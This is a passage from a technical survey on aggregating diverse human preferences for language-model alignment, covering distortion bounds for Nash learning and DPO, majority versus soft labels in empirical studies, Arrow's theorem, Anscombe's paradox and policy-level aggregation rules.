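The researchers consider the second row a plausible case and call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. The bounds get worse as raters become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal which response people prefer but not by how much.

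### Why no method can do better

The lower bound comes from a population in which every pairwise comparison splits evenly. One special response is worth 1 to a small minority and 0 to everyone else. Every other response is worth a small amount to the majority and 0 to the minority. The minority is just large enough that the special response wins exactly half its votes against each of the others.

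With η = 10 and a small amount of 0.01, the minority is 4.8% of the population. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of each other response. A method given only 50–50 votes cannot identify the special response. With 100 responses, it must give at least one label a probability of at most 1%. If that label belongs to the special response, the method loses a factor of 4.8 in average utility. Adding more responses and reducing the majority's utilities brings this factor up to D(10), which is 5.00.

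### Why Nash learning reaches the limit

The proof for Nash learning replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Write s for σ(η) − ½, the largest possible lead over an even vote. A person who prefers y to z by d picks y with probability at most ½ + (η/4) · d, because the curve is steepest at zero. If the person prefers z by d, the probability of picking y is at most ½ − s · d, because the curve lies below the straight line between its values at −1 and 0. Since utilities are never negative and η/4 is at least s, both cases satisfy

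P(person picks y over z) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · u(y) − s · u(z)

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so it still holds after averaging over the whole population and over the responses that two policies produce. Now let y come from the Nash policy and z from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy never loses to another policy on average, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Therefore

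(η/4) · (Nash policy's average utility) ≥ s · (best average utility)

The best average utility is at most η/(4s) times the Nash policy's, and η/(4s) equals D(η).

The proof requires only that the Nash policy win at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, whichever policy that is. The same proof applies if a penalty keeps both players near the reference policy, but the comparison is then with the best policy among those no further from the reference than the Nash policy. This comparison gets easier as the penalty gets stronger. A policy that stayed at the reference would pass perfectly, because it would be compared only with itself.

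The guarantee also assumes that the developer knows the win probability of every pair. With finite data, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of raters, but it is large when some responses rarely appear in comparisons. In practice, a preference model fills in the missing pairs, and the theorem doesn't cover that model's errors.

### Why pooled fitting loses more

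The response with the highest Borda score does well against an average opponent, but that opponent may be far from the best response. The proof therefore applies the straight-line bound twice, first to relate the winner to the average opponent and then to relate the average opponent to the best response, which gives D(η)². Nobody has shown whether the true worst case is closer to η or to η².

The lower bound for pooled fitting comes from a population like this one, with η = 10:

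| Share of population | Utility of J | Utility of K | Utility of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.3% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 90.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

J and L each win half their votes against K. Suppose the last group liked L very slightly more, so that L won just over half, and almost every comparison involved K. L would then have the highest Borda score, and pooled fitting would return it, even though its average utility is 0.0095 and J's is 0.076, eight times as much. Nash learning without a penalty would not return L, because J beats L by 52% to 48%, and that result counts however rarely raters compare the two.

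### When DPO also has a penalty

DPO and reward-model RLHF have the same distortion in this analysis, because at the optimum they produce the same policy. A penalty can make their worst case much worse, with a loss that grows exponentially in η. Here is an example with η = 10:

| Share of population | Utility of Q | Utility of R | Utility of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

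S is by far the best response, and Q is far better than R. Q beats R in 73% of direct comparisons, but suppose nearly all the comparisons involve S. Q beats S in 0.035% of votes, while R beats S in 0.050% because a few people strongly prefer R. The fitted scores then rank S first, R second and Q last, because a single set of scores can't match all three win rates and the loss gives little weight to the rare comparisons between Q and R.

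Without a penalty, this mistake would not matter, since the policy would return S. But if the reference policy writes Q and R equally often and almost never writes S, the penalty keeps the trained policy from moving to S, and it moves almost entirely to R instead. The best policy at a similar distance from the reference would return Q, which has about 220 times the average utility of R. With η = 4.6, a version of this example with a minority of 3.5% gives a ratio of about 6, compared with Nash learning's guarantee of 2.34.

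The example is extreme because it requires S to appear in the comparisons thousands of times as often as Q or R (or in thousands of near-identical versions), even though the model almost never writes it. Milder mismatches are common, such as when developers train a small model on comparisons between answers from larger ones. The case where the pairs come from the reference policy itself, the textbook procedure, remains open. *Distortion of AI Alignment* gives only the lower bound of about η for it.

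If developers need not draw the two responses in a pair independently, pooled fitting has no distortion bound that depends on η alone, even without a penalty. The proof builds a chain of responses for three equal groups. The first response is worth ⅓ to everyone. Each later response takes everything from the group that has the most and gives each of the other two groups a little less than half of it. With η = 5, the second response is worth 0, 0.49 and 0.49 to the three groups, and it beats the first with 51% of the vote although its average is lower. The averages along the chain are 0.333, 0.325, 0.305, 0.265, 0.244 and continue towards zero.

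If raters almost always compare neighbours in the chain, each response beats the one before it, so the fitted scores rise along the chain and the policy returns the last and worst response. A developer who only compared each answer with its latest revision would collect this kind of data. The researchers raise a similar worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting the same model to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others.

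### What the worst case leaves out

A distortion bound describes the worst possible population, so it does not show which method will do better on ordinary data. In the three-group population with η = 10, A beats both other responses, so unpenalised Nash learning returns A, which has an average utility of 0.595. Pooled fitting on equally common pairs returns B, the best response, which has an average utility of 0.77. Nash learning therefore loses a factor of 1.3 here, even though its guarantee is optimal and that of pooled fitting is weaker.

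Survey data suggest that the sensitivity behind the bad cases arises for some questions but not all. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each answer. Changing the mix of opponents could change the order of the Borda scores for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer for 136 of those. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the probability between answers was enough to change the order. The test used estimated utilities and a handful of fixed answers per question, and it did not measure how much a change of order would reduce welfare.

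The ratio also depends on where utility is zero, which comparisons do not reveal. In the 51 to 49 example, adding 1 to every utility changes no votes but reduces the ratio between B and A from 96 to 1.5. How serious a factor of 2.34 is therefore depends on whether zero utility means, say, a useless answer or a harmful one. Limiting everyone's utilities to the same range from 0 to 1 also assumes that the most a person could have at stake is the same for everyone.

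Distortion is based on average utility, so a policy can have low distortion and still give one group almost nothing. Measuring distortion separately for each group is a stricter test.

### Two answers from one person

The limit of D(η) applies to methods that use one comparison from each person. With several comparisons from each person, the limit still holds for any rule that rarely returns a Condorcet loser, meaning a response that loses a majority vote to every other response. Borda's rule and Nash learning both meet this condition. In the coin-flip population, the minority's response can narrowly lose every vote and still be worth five times as much as the others. A developer who wants to use the extra comparisons to raise average utility must therefore sometimes return a Condorcet loser, which would be hard to defend to the majority.

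Having each person judge the same pair twice is enough to distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, because only people with a preference repeat their choices reliably.

A second answer on the same pair shows how much people differ, but not which side cares more. In the population where 32% love A and 68% slightly prefer B, people choose A twice exactly as often as they choose B twice (37% each). A third answer would show which side cares more, since 33% of people would choose A all three times and only 27% would choose B all three times. This assumes that people judge afresh each time. If they remember and repeat their first answer, a second one adds nothing.

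Developers can avoid the memory problem by asking about different pairs, if some structure connects those pairs. A common assumption is that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response, with each type of person having its own weights. Halpern and colleagues report that, under this assumption and other mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which types exist and how common each one is, but one is not.

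They add that developers could then optimise any social welfare function. To use the Nash product or the worst-off rule, however, developers would still need to know the zero point of each type's utility, which they cannot learn from any number of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities ranks responses the same way wherever those zero points lie.

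### One choice among three

A single answer can also carry more information if the question offers three responses instead of two. The logistic function is symmetric, with σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, so if half the population has exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, every pair splits 50 to 50, however strong the preferences are. Choices among three responses do not have this symmetry.

Suppose half the raters give three responses scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 2 and 4. In the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks each response with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The first half picks the three responses 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, and the second half does the reverse. Overall, the first and third responses get 44% each and the middle one gets 12%, whereas an indifferent population would pick each a third of the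 time. Asking each person to choose among all three can therefore distinguish the two populations, which one pairwise choice per person can't do however many people are asked, because both populations split evenly on every pair.

Halpern and colleagues cite work by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showing that best-of-three choices identify the distribution of preferences almost completely, under suitable conditions and with unlimited data. With realistic amounts of data, the gain from a third option can be small. In the EM-DPO experiment on invented personalities, moving from two options to three raised accuracy by only a few percentage points. Halpern and colleagues also mention the time a person takes to choose, which is easier to collect and can indicate how strong the preference is.

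### Training directly on the average

Knowing that the data contain the average is not the same as having a loss that finds it. DPO's loss uses σ of the average score gap, while the votes show the average of σ over people's individual gaps. (The gaps here are in scores, which already include η.) Shirali and colleagues correct for part of the difference with a standard approximation:

average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ · σ″(average gap) · (variance of the gap)

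Here σ″ is the second derivative of σ, which measures how the curve bends. DPO in effect sets the variance to zero. No method that minimises an average loss can estimate the variance from anonymous comparisons, but pairs of labels from the same person make it possible. The researchers train a second model to predict the chance that one person gives two particular answers. From this they get the variance of people's choice probabilities, which they divide by the squared slope of σ to estimate the variance of the gaps.

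The approximation is reliable only when people's gaps are fairly similar. In the three-group population with η = 1, A wins 46.0% of votes against B. Putting the true average gap into DPO's formula gives 45.6%, and the corrected formula gives 45.9%. With η = 10, the gaps are ten times as wide and A wins 52% of votes, but DPO's formula gives 15% and the corrected formula gives 120%, which is not a possible probability.

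In a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three equally common types, the best policy favoured two responses, each strongly liked by one type, while DPO favoured a compromise between them. The corrected loss moved the policy towards those two responses, and doubling the correction moved it further.

An exact method needs more information. Suppose one member of every type labels every pair, and all types are equally common. If there are k types with score gaps d₁ to d_k, the chance that all of them prefer y is the product of the σ(dᵢ), and the chance that all prefer z is the product of the σ(−dᵢ). Since σ(d)/σ(−d) equals e^d, the ratio of the two products is e raised to the sum of the gaps. So among the pairs on which everyone agrees,

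P(all prefer y, given that all agree) = σ( k · average gap )

DPO can use this formula directly. The developer keeps only the unanimous pairs and multiplies the policy's implicit score gap by k:

−log σ( k · [ β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

With enough data, minimising this loss gives the policy that is best for the average reward. The loss can learn about a divided population from the cases where people agree, because noise sometimes makes people with opposite preferences choose the same response, and they agree more often on the one with the higher average reward.

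The price is the data that the loss throws away. If the three groups counted equally and η were 10, all three would agree on A against B only 9% of the time. To respect the groups' real sizes of 55%, 30% and 15%, the developer would need 20 representatives, 11 from group 1, six from group 2 and three from group 3. They would agree on fewer than one such pair in ten billion. A cleverer loss cannot rescue the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best average must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. (The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give them.)

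Researchers tested the unanimous loss by training Meta's Llama-3-8B on relabelled chatbot conversations. Three simulated types of rater preferred long, short and medium-length texts, respectively. The trained policy ranked pairs in line with the average reward 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But the researchers drew new labels for each pair until the three types agreed, so the test lost no data to disagreement. Real raters would have to judge the same pair repeatedly, and their answers would probably not change.

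Shirali and colleagues therefore suggest a less direct method for practical use. Developers train a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards, relabel all the pairs with the average and run ordinary DPO on the result. This uses every comparison and finds the right policy if each type's reward can be learned, but it requires training and storing several models. In each learned reward, strength of feeling is still multiplied by consistency of choice, so a type whose members choose carelessly counts for less in the average than its utilities warrant.

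## What trained models show about majority labels

In theory, majority labels steer training towards the Condorcet winner, but they discard every dissenting vote, and developers rarely have more than a few votes per response. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes hard labels, which record one verdict, from soft labels, which record a distribution of verdicts. It reports that soft labels can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. But predicting a label is a different task from writing a response, so language models trained on both kinds of label provide better evidence.

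### Ratings from different social groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Together they gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer.

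People who rated the same answer gave different ratings in 85% of cases. Some of the differences followed social groups.

| Group | Compared with | Change in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity −18%, stereotypical bias −21% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity +28%, emotional awareness +27% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity +58%, emotional awareness +44% |
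| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness −41% |

The regression tables of Ali and colleagues show that these percentages are changes in odds, so they look larger than the underlying differences in opinion. If 50% of women agree that an answer is toxic, 18% lower odds mean that about 45% of otherwise similar men agree.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. When each group supplied the same number of ratings, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters'.

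The choice of raters has a measurable but small effect. The effect is harder to interpret for emotional awareness, because conservative and Black raters had rated the same answers higher on it. Their standard may differ from GPT-4o-mini's, in which case a lower score could mean that the model had learned their standard well.

### Majority voting against keeping every rating

Another experiment used the same toxicity ratings in five ways. The table gives the change in toxicity relative to the models before this training.

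| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Most common rating ("majority vote") | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses it.

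Part of the gap probably comes from having so few raters and five categories. When two raters disagree, or three all choose differently, there is no most common rating, so the researchers picked one at random. In those cases, majority voting is equivalent to using a single rater, which would explain why the two methods had almost the same result. Requiring full agreement kept only about 15% of the answers, so a shortage of data may explain that method's poor result.

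Averaging, like majority voting, reduces the ratings to one label per answer and hides any disagreement, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore better evidence for averaging ratings than for preserving disagreement.

These majority labels also differ from those in Condorcet's argument because they come from ratings of single answers, not votes between two answers. Suppose five people rate the toxicity of one answer 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the same people, in the same order, rate another 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first answer has the lower most common rating, 1 compared with 2, but three of the five people rated the second answer less toxic.

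Lower toxicity also does not mean that stakeholders are more satisfied. A model can lower its toxicity score by saying very little, and this experiment did not measure whether the answers were still helpful. The raters did not judge the trained models either. On a general-knowledge test, which the researchers included only to check basic ability, keeping every rating did better than majority voting for four of the seven models and worse for three.

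### Rating scales and training algorithms

Ali and colleagues also converted the five-point ratings to coarser scales. Training on five points reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two, so the reduction was 22% larger with five points than with two. DPO can only use pairs in which one answer has a better rating than the other, and a coarser scale turns small differences into ties. The binary version also dropped all neutral ratings. The result shows the harm from discarding detail after collecting it, but people who see only two options might use them differently.

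To compare the algorithms, the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimization, which compares responses within a batch, lowered toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. That method normally needs a reward for every newly written answer, but people had rated only the existing ones, so its result depends heavily on how new answers get their rewards. A single comparison is weak evidence about the two algorithms in general.

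Combining the two goals also made the reduction in toxicity smaller, from 0.243 with DPO on toxicity ratings alone to 0.159 with the emotional awareness ratings added to the same pool. People rated about a fifth of the emotionally aware answers as toxic too, so some answers could be preferred for one goal and rejected for the other.

### Weighting each pair by the strength of consensus

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, replace the majority label with a number for how strongly the group prefers one response. They borrow from fuzzy group decision-making, which represents a vague judgement as a range. Their method has three steps before training:

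1. Turn each rater's judgement into a low, a middle and a high value. "A is slightly better" becomes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a tie becomes 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.
2. For each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, estimate the group's typical view, sort the raters by their distance from it, and take a weighted average of their judgements.
3. Combine the criteria, giving more weight to those on which raters agree, and average the three values to get the consensus strength μ.

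Training then minimises

−E[ μ · log σ(d) + (1 − μ) · log σ(−d) ]

where d is the gap between the implicit DPO scores of the two responses. This is the loss of pooled DPO with μ in place of the vote share, so an evenly disputed pair gives the policy no reason to favour either response.

The method's novelty is therefore in how it calculates μ, which gives dissenters less influence than counting votes does. With four raters and the paper's settings, the rater furthest from the typical view gets about 7% of the weight instead of 25%. If three raters consider A clearly better and one considers B clearly better, their average judgement is 0.70, but μ is about 0.83. Criteria that divide the raters also count for less, which is hard to reconcile with preserving minority views.

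The main tests used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and two sets of human judgements, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes MultiPref as 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. For each dataset, Pan and colleagues tested the models on 200 pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement. On the high-disagreement pairs, the score is 1 minus the average distance between the predicted win probability and 50%, so a model that always predicts 50% scores 1.

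| Test | Original model | DPO on majority labels | Fuzzy DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, accuracy on agreed pairs | 72.5% | 79.5% | 90.0% |
| MultiPref, score on disputed pairs | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.921 |
| HelpSteer2, accuracy on agreed pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| HelpSteer2, score on disputed pairs | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.922 |

Chance in the choice of the 200 test pairs would not easily explain the 10.5-point lead on MultiPref, so graded labels look better than majority labels here. Softening every label by the same amount gave 71% accuracy, compared with 74% for ordinary DPO, which suggests that the labels have to reflect how much raters agree on each pair. The main comparison doesn't include DPO trained on every individual judgement, so it can't show whether the fuzzy calculation improves on pooling those judgements.

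In one of the paper's own checks, using only the middle value of each judgement lowered accuracy on MultiPref from 90.0% to 85.5%. But every range in the method is symmetric and equally wide, so the published formulas give the same μ with or without the outer values. The drop must therefore come from something else, perhaps variation between training runs. The same variation could explain part of the lead over DPO.

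On disputed pairs, majority labels made the model only slightly more confident, and the fuzzy version stayed close to the original model. Predicting 50% is right only for an evenly split group, not for one that splits 75 to 25. On disputed prompts, the fuzzy model wrote more varied text than the original and DPO wrote less varied text, but text can vary in wording without including each side's opinion.

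Pan and colleagues also used several voting rules to label data for ordinary DPO. Accuracy was 78.5% with majority voting, 78.5% with Borda, 79.5% with Condorcet and 81.5% with Copeland, compared with 85.5% with their own labels. This is a limited test of the rival targets because the voters were four language models. With only two responses, all four rules choose the same winner, so their labels can differ only through ties, the handling of several criteria, or prompts with more than two responses. The accuracy test used 200 pairs on which the annotators largely agreed, where the choice of rule matters least, and a difference of one percentage point is two pairs.

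### Changing whose comparisons count

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) also trained on comparisons from identified people, but they varied whose comparisons counted, not the voting rule. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people of known backgrounds talk to several language models and score the replies. A lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies chose 145 raters who, as a group, matched US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status to within 10% for each category.

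One set of Llama models, with up to 8 billion parameters, was trained only on this panel's comparisons. Another was trained on all raters' comparisons, with each rater weighted by their chance of being selected. An automatic judge assessed the models against 75 principles that a representative US panel had produced separately. The panel-only models ranked first under all six ways of combining the rankings, and the weighted models ranked above models trained on the unweighted data. The differences grew with model size.

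Sana and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same loss when averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. The weighted version uses more data, so the panel-only version's lead may reflect the particular panel they drew. The comparison between weighted and unweighted data is better evidence that representation matters, although the weighting also stops prolific raters from having extra influence, which could explain part of the gain. Every version used pooled DPO, and PRISM would be a poor source of majority labels anyway, because only one person scored each set of replies.

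### Simulated stakeholders and automatic judges

*Whose Gold?* notes that few preference datasets keep each annotator's labels, and that HelpSteer2's standard release contains no annotator identities. This helps explain why researchers studying group preferences so often invent the stakeholders, for example by simulating users who prefer long answers or by treating helpfulness and brevity as two voters. Simulation is a good way to check whether an algorithm reaches its target, because the researchers know the true preferences, but it can't show whether real groups have preferences like the simulated ones.

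Asking a language model to imitate real people does not reliably solve this. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of detecting sexism in Arabic comments, gave language models a few examples of an annotator's labels and asked for that person's judgement. The imitations did not consistently match the annotators better than simply asking the model for one verdict. Training classifiers on soft or individual labels also changed which comments they got right more than it improved their overall match with people. These results temper the 53% figure, although classifying comments differs from writing answers.

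Automatic judges may favour the majority as well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders. Some of this is expected because a majority label contains fewer individual mistakes. But if the outvoted coder holds a real minority opinion, a judge that follows the majority will score a policy lower for expressing it.

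Judges can also be unreliable on the prompts where aggregation rules give different results. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared average human scores with scores from language-model judges, reward models and a measure of how predictable a text is. On the examples with the most disagreement between pairs of annotators, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.34. Ali and colleagues checked their judge against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. A check with two experts can catch gross errors but can't show whether conservatives and liberals would accept the same scores.

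### Letting new group members vote

To test the Condorcet target directly, researchers would have new members of each group vote between policies trained under different rules. They would first have many identified people compare the same few responses to each prompt, then select prompts where the Condorcet winner differs from the response with the highest Borda score. They would train separate copies of one model using pooled votes, majority labels, Nash learning, a welfare rule and a proportional rule. The copies should end up about equally far from the reference policy, because majority labels can otherwise push a policy much further than pooled votes do.

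People who took no part in the training would then choose between two responses, one from each of two policies, without knowing which policy wrote which. If majority labels work as intended, the policy trained on them should win more than half the votes against each of the other policies.

In the three-group population, with β = 0.1, IPO on majority labels is expected to get only about 54% of the votes against pooled DPO. Researchers would need about 1,000 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting that lead, and more if the same people voted repeatedly. They should also ask voters how satisfied they are with each response and report the results by group, because the majority policy could win the vote even if groups 2 and 3 got almost nothing from its responses.

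## Whether a group can be treated as one evaluator

All the single-policy methods assume that a developer can combine many people's judgements into those of one evaluator. The evaluator may be a fitted score, a table of majority votes or a welfare function, and the developer trains the policy on its judgements as if they came from one person. Arrow's theorem limits how consistent such an evaluator can be on a single prompt. Anscombe's paradox shows that even when the evaluator's judgements match the majority's on every prompt, the resulting policy can be one that most people would vote against.

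### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow published his theorem in the early 1950s. It concerns rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and return a verdict on each pair: one option is better for the group, or the two tie. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, define five conditions for such a rule:

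- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers y to z, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the verdict on y and z depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- Transitivity: the verdicts fit together into one ranking, possibly with ties.

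With at least three options and two people, no rule meets all five.

A simpler version has a short proof. If the rule treats all people alike and all responses alike, independence means that its verdict on a pair depends only on how many people prefer each response. The proof considers what the rule could do when three people vote 2 to 1.

- If the majority wins, the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is a cycle.
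- If the minority wins, the same rankings give the reverse cycle.
- If the vote counts as a tie, the rankings A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C make A tie with B and B tie with C. But all three people prefer A to C, so unanimity puts A above C, and the verdicts don't fit together.

Arrow's theorem extends this to rules that treat people or responses unequally, short of dictatorship.

Any method that ranks responses from rankings alone must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. Majority voting meets every condition except transitivity. Pooled training always yields a ranking, because scores are numbers, but it violates independence, since removing C from the three-group population moves A above B. Livson and Prokopenko also prove that a rule meeting the other four conditions will, for some population, produce a cycle through all the responses, so that none beats all the others.

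The theorem doesn't cover lotteries, which need no ranking. That is how the maximal lottery can satisfy a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions.

Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to utilities that can be compared between people. Average utility always gives a consistent ranking, and the order of A and B depends only on what people get from A and B. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if utilities can't be compared between people. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* argues that voting theorists may legitimately make such comparisons. When raters choose inconsistently between pairs of options, their choices fall between rankings and utilities.

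Finally, the theorem requires a rule that works for every population. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of people is odd, majority voting meets all the other conditions. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, by Le Breton and Weymark, surveys whether Arrow's conditions can be met together under restrictions that arise in economics. Arrow's theorem is a good reason to distrust a reward model that a developer presents as the group's own ranking, but it doesn't show that training one policy for a group is a mistake.

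### Winning every prompt and losing the vote

*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three yes-or-no issues. For group preference optimization, the voters are stakeholders, the issues are prompts, and each stakeholder judges a policy by how many of its answers they agree with.

| Stakeholder | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Agrees with "always yes" | Agrees with "always no" |
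|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Suppose five stakeholders vote yes or no on each of three prompts, and yes wins every prompt by 3 votes to 2. A policy that follows the majority then always answers yes. But stakeholders 1, 2 and 3 each voted no on two of the three prompts, so they would prefer a policy that always answers no. If the group voted between the two policies, the one that always answers no would win 3 to 2. Voting theorists call this Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

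No other policy beats all the rest, because changing a "no" to a "yes" on any prompt gains three votes and loses two. "Always no" therefore loses to yes-no-no, which loses to yes-yes-no, which loses to "always yes". But "always yes" loses to "always no", so these policies form a Condorcet cycle even though "yes" wins the vote on each prompt.

Nash learning favours "always yes" because its objective averages win probabilities over prompts, as Halpern and colleagues set out. "Always yes" beats "always no" with 60% of the votes on each prompt, so its average is 60%. It would get 40% in a vote on whole policies. The average includes all 15 judgements, nine of which are yes, while in a vote on policies each of the five people has one vote, regardless of how many of the answers they like.

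If all the prompts matter equally, the average is the better guide here. Switching to "always no" would give three people one more answer they prefer and two people three fewer. But people choosing between two chatbots choose whole policies, and three of these five would choose the one that always says no.

The paradox can't occur if the majority averages at least three quarters across the prompts. If most people preferred the opposite policy, fewer than half would agree with the majority policy on more than half the prompts. Even if those people agreed with every answer and everyone else agreed with exactly half, the average majority would be below three quarters. Baharav and colleagues extend this rule, which goes back to Carl Wagner, to prompts of unequal importance. They also show that if everyone weighs the prompts alike and the majority is at least three quarters on every prompt, the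 majority policy beats or ties with every alternative.

Contested prompts have smaller majorities. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports a result by Deb and Kelsey that the paradox is always possible unless the number of voters or issues is small. Baharav and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy survives all head-to-head votes is co-NP-hard, so developers have no fast way to check this in every case unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

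A weaker requirement is that the policy should at least not lose to its exact opposite. When all stakeholders give the prompts the same weights, there is always a policy that meets this requirement and agrees with the majority on prompts carrying more than half the total weight. In the example, yes-yes-no qualifies because four stakeholders agree with two of its three answers, although stakeholder 3 agrees with none. If stakeholders weigh the prompts differently from one another, the policies that meet the requirement can be arbitrarily far from the majority's answers.

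### Ranking whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia have people rank whole policies instead of responses. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. There are infinitely many policies, so a person's rank for a policy is the fraction of this space, by volume, that the person likes less. Stretching or shifting a person's utilities leaves this fraction unchanged, so nobody gains influence by using larger numbers.

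In the three-prompt example, a policy consists of three probabilities of saying yes, one per prompt, so the possible policies form a cube. Stakeholders 1 to 3 each rank "always yes" above one sixth of the cube and "always no" above five sixths. Stakeholders 4 and 5 rank "always yes" above all other policies and "always no" above none. A Borda count over policies averages these fractions across stakeholders, which gives both policies exactly 50%. The policy that answers yes, yes and no gets 67%, so the count ranks it above "always yes", although most stakeholders would answer yes to the third prompt.

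Alamdari and colleagues also study a fairness rule that selects the policy whose lowest rank across all the people is highest. In the example, that policy answers every prompt with a coin toss, and each person prefers it to exactly half of the cube. For any set of people, the policy at the space's centre of mass has a lowest rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so everyone prefers the central policy to at least that share of the others. The central policy doesn't depend on people's preferences, so the algorithm searches for one with a higher lowest rank.

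Another of their rules gives each group veto power in proportion to its size. The members take turns striking out the policies they like least, each removing about an equal share of the policy space, and the final policy comes from what remains.

Researchers tested several rules on a simulated task in which five people each cared about a different warehouse and an inspector could visit only one at a time. The Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well, was 0.02 for both the fairness rule and the Borda count, 0.29 for the rule that favors the worst-off person, and 0.44 for the rule that maximizes the total reward. The last two rules did badly partly because the experiment varied the scales of people's rewards at random.

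The researchers write that the method needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, situations and actions, and a language model has vastly more possible responses than that. With so many responses, the problem of near-duplicates also returns. If the model could word "yes" in six ways and "no" in only one, a randomly drawn policy would say yes about 86% of the time, and everyone's ranks would change even though their preferences had not.

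### Who counts as a stakeholder

Each of these rules needs a list of evaluators and a weight for each. Pooled training sets the weights implicitly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that pooled training gives everyone the same expected welfare as a lottery that draws a rater for each question and copies that rater's choice. Each rater's chance of being drawn equals their share of the labels. The result applies to a model that chooses between two responses at a time, when people's utilities are linear in known features and training and use involve the same questions. It also assumes that the deployed model chooses with the probabilities it learned, so it fails when a weak penalty sharpens them.

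When a rule counts groups, the choice of weights becomes visible. If each country counts once, a resident of Iceland has several thousand times the weight of a resident of India. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. In the three-group population, C wins under the Nash product that counts each group once, with 0.25 against 0.16 for B. If the developer splits group 1 into two halves with identical preferences, B wins with 0.128 against 0.125 for C.

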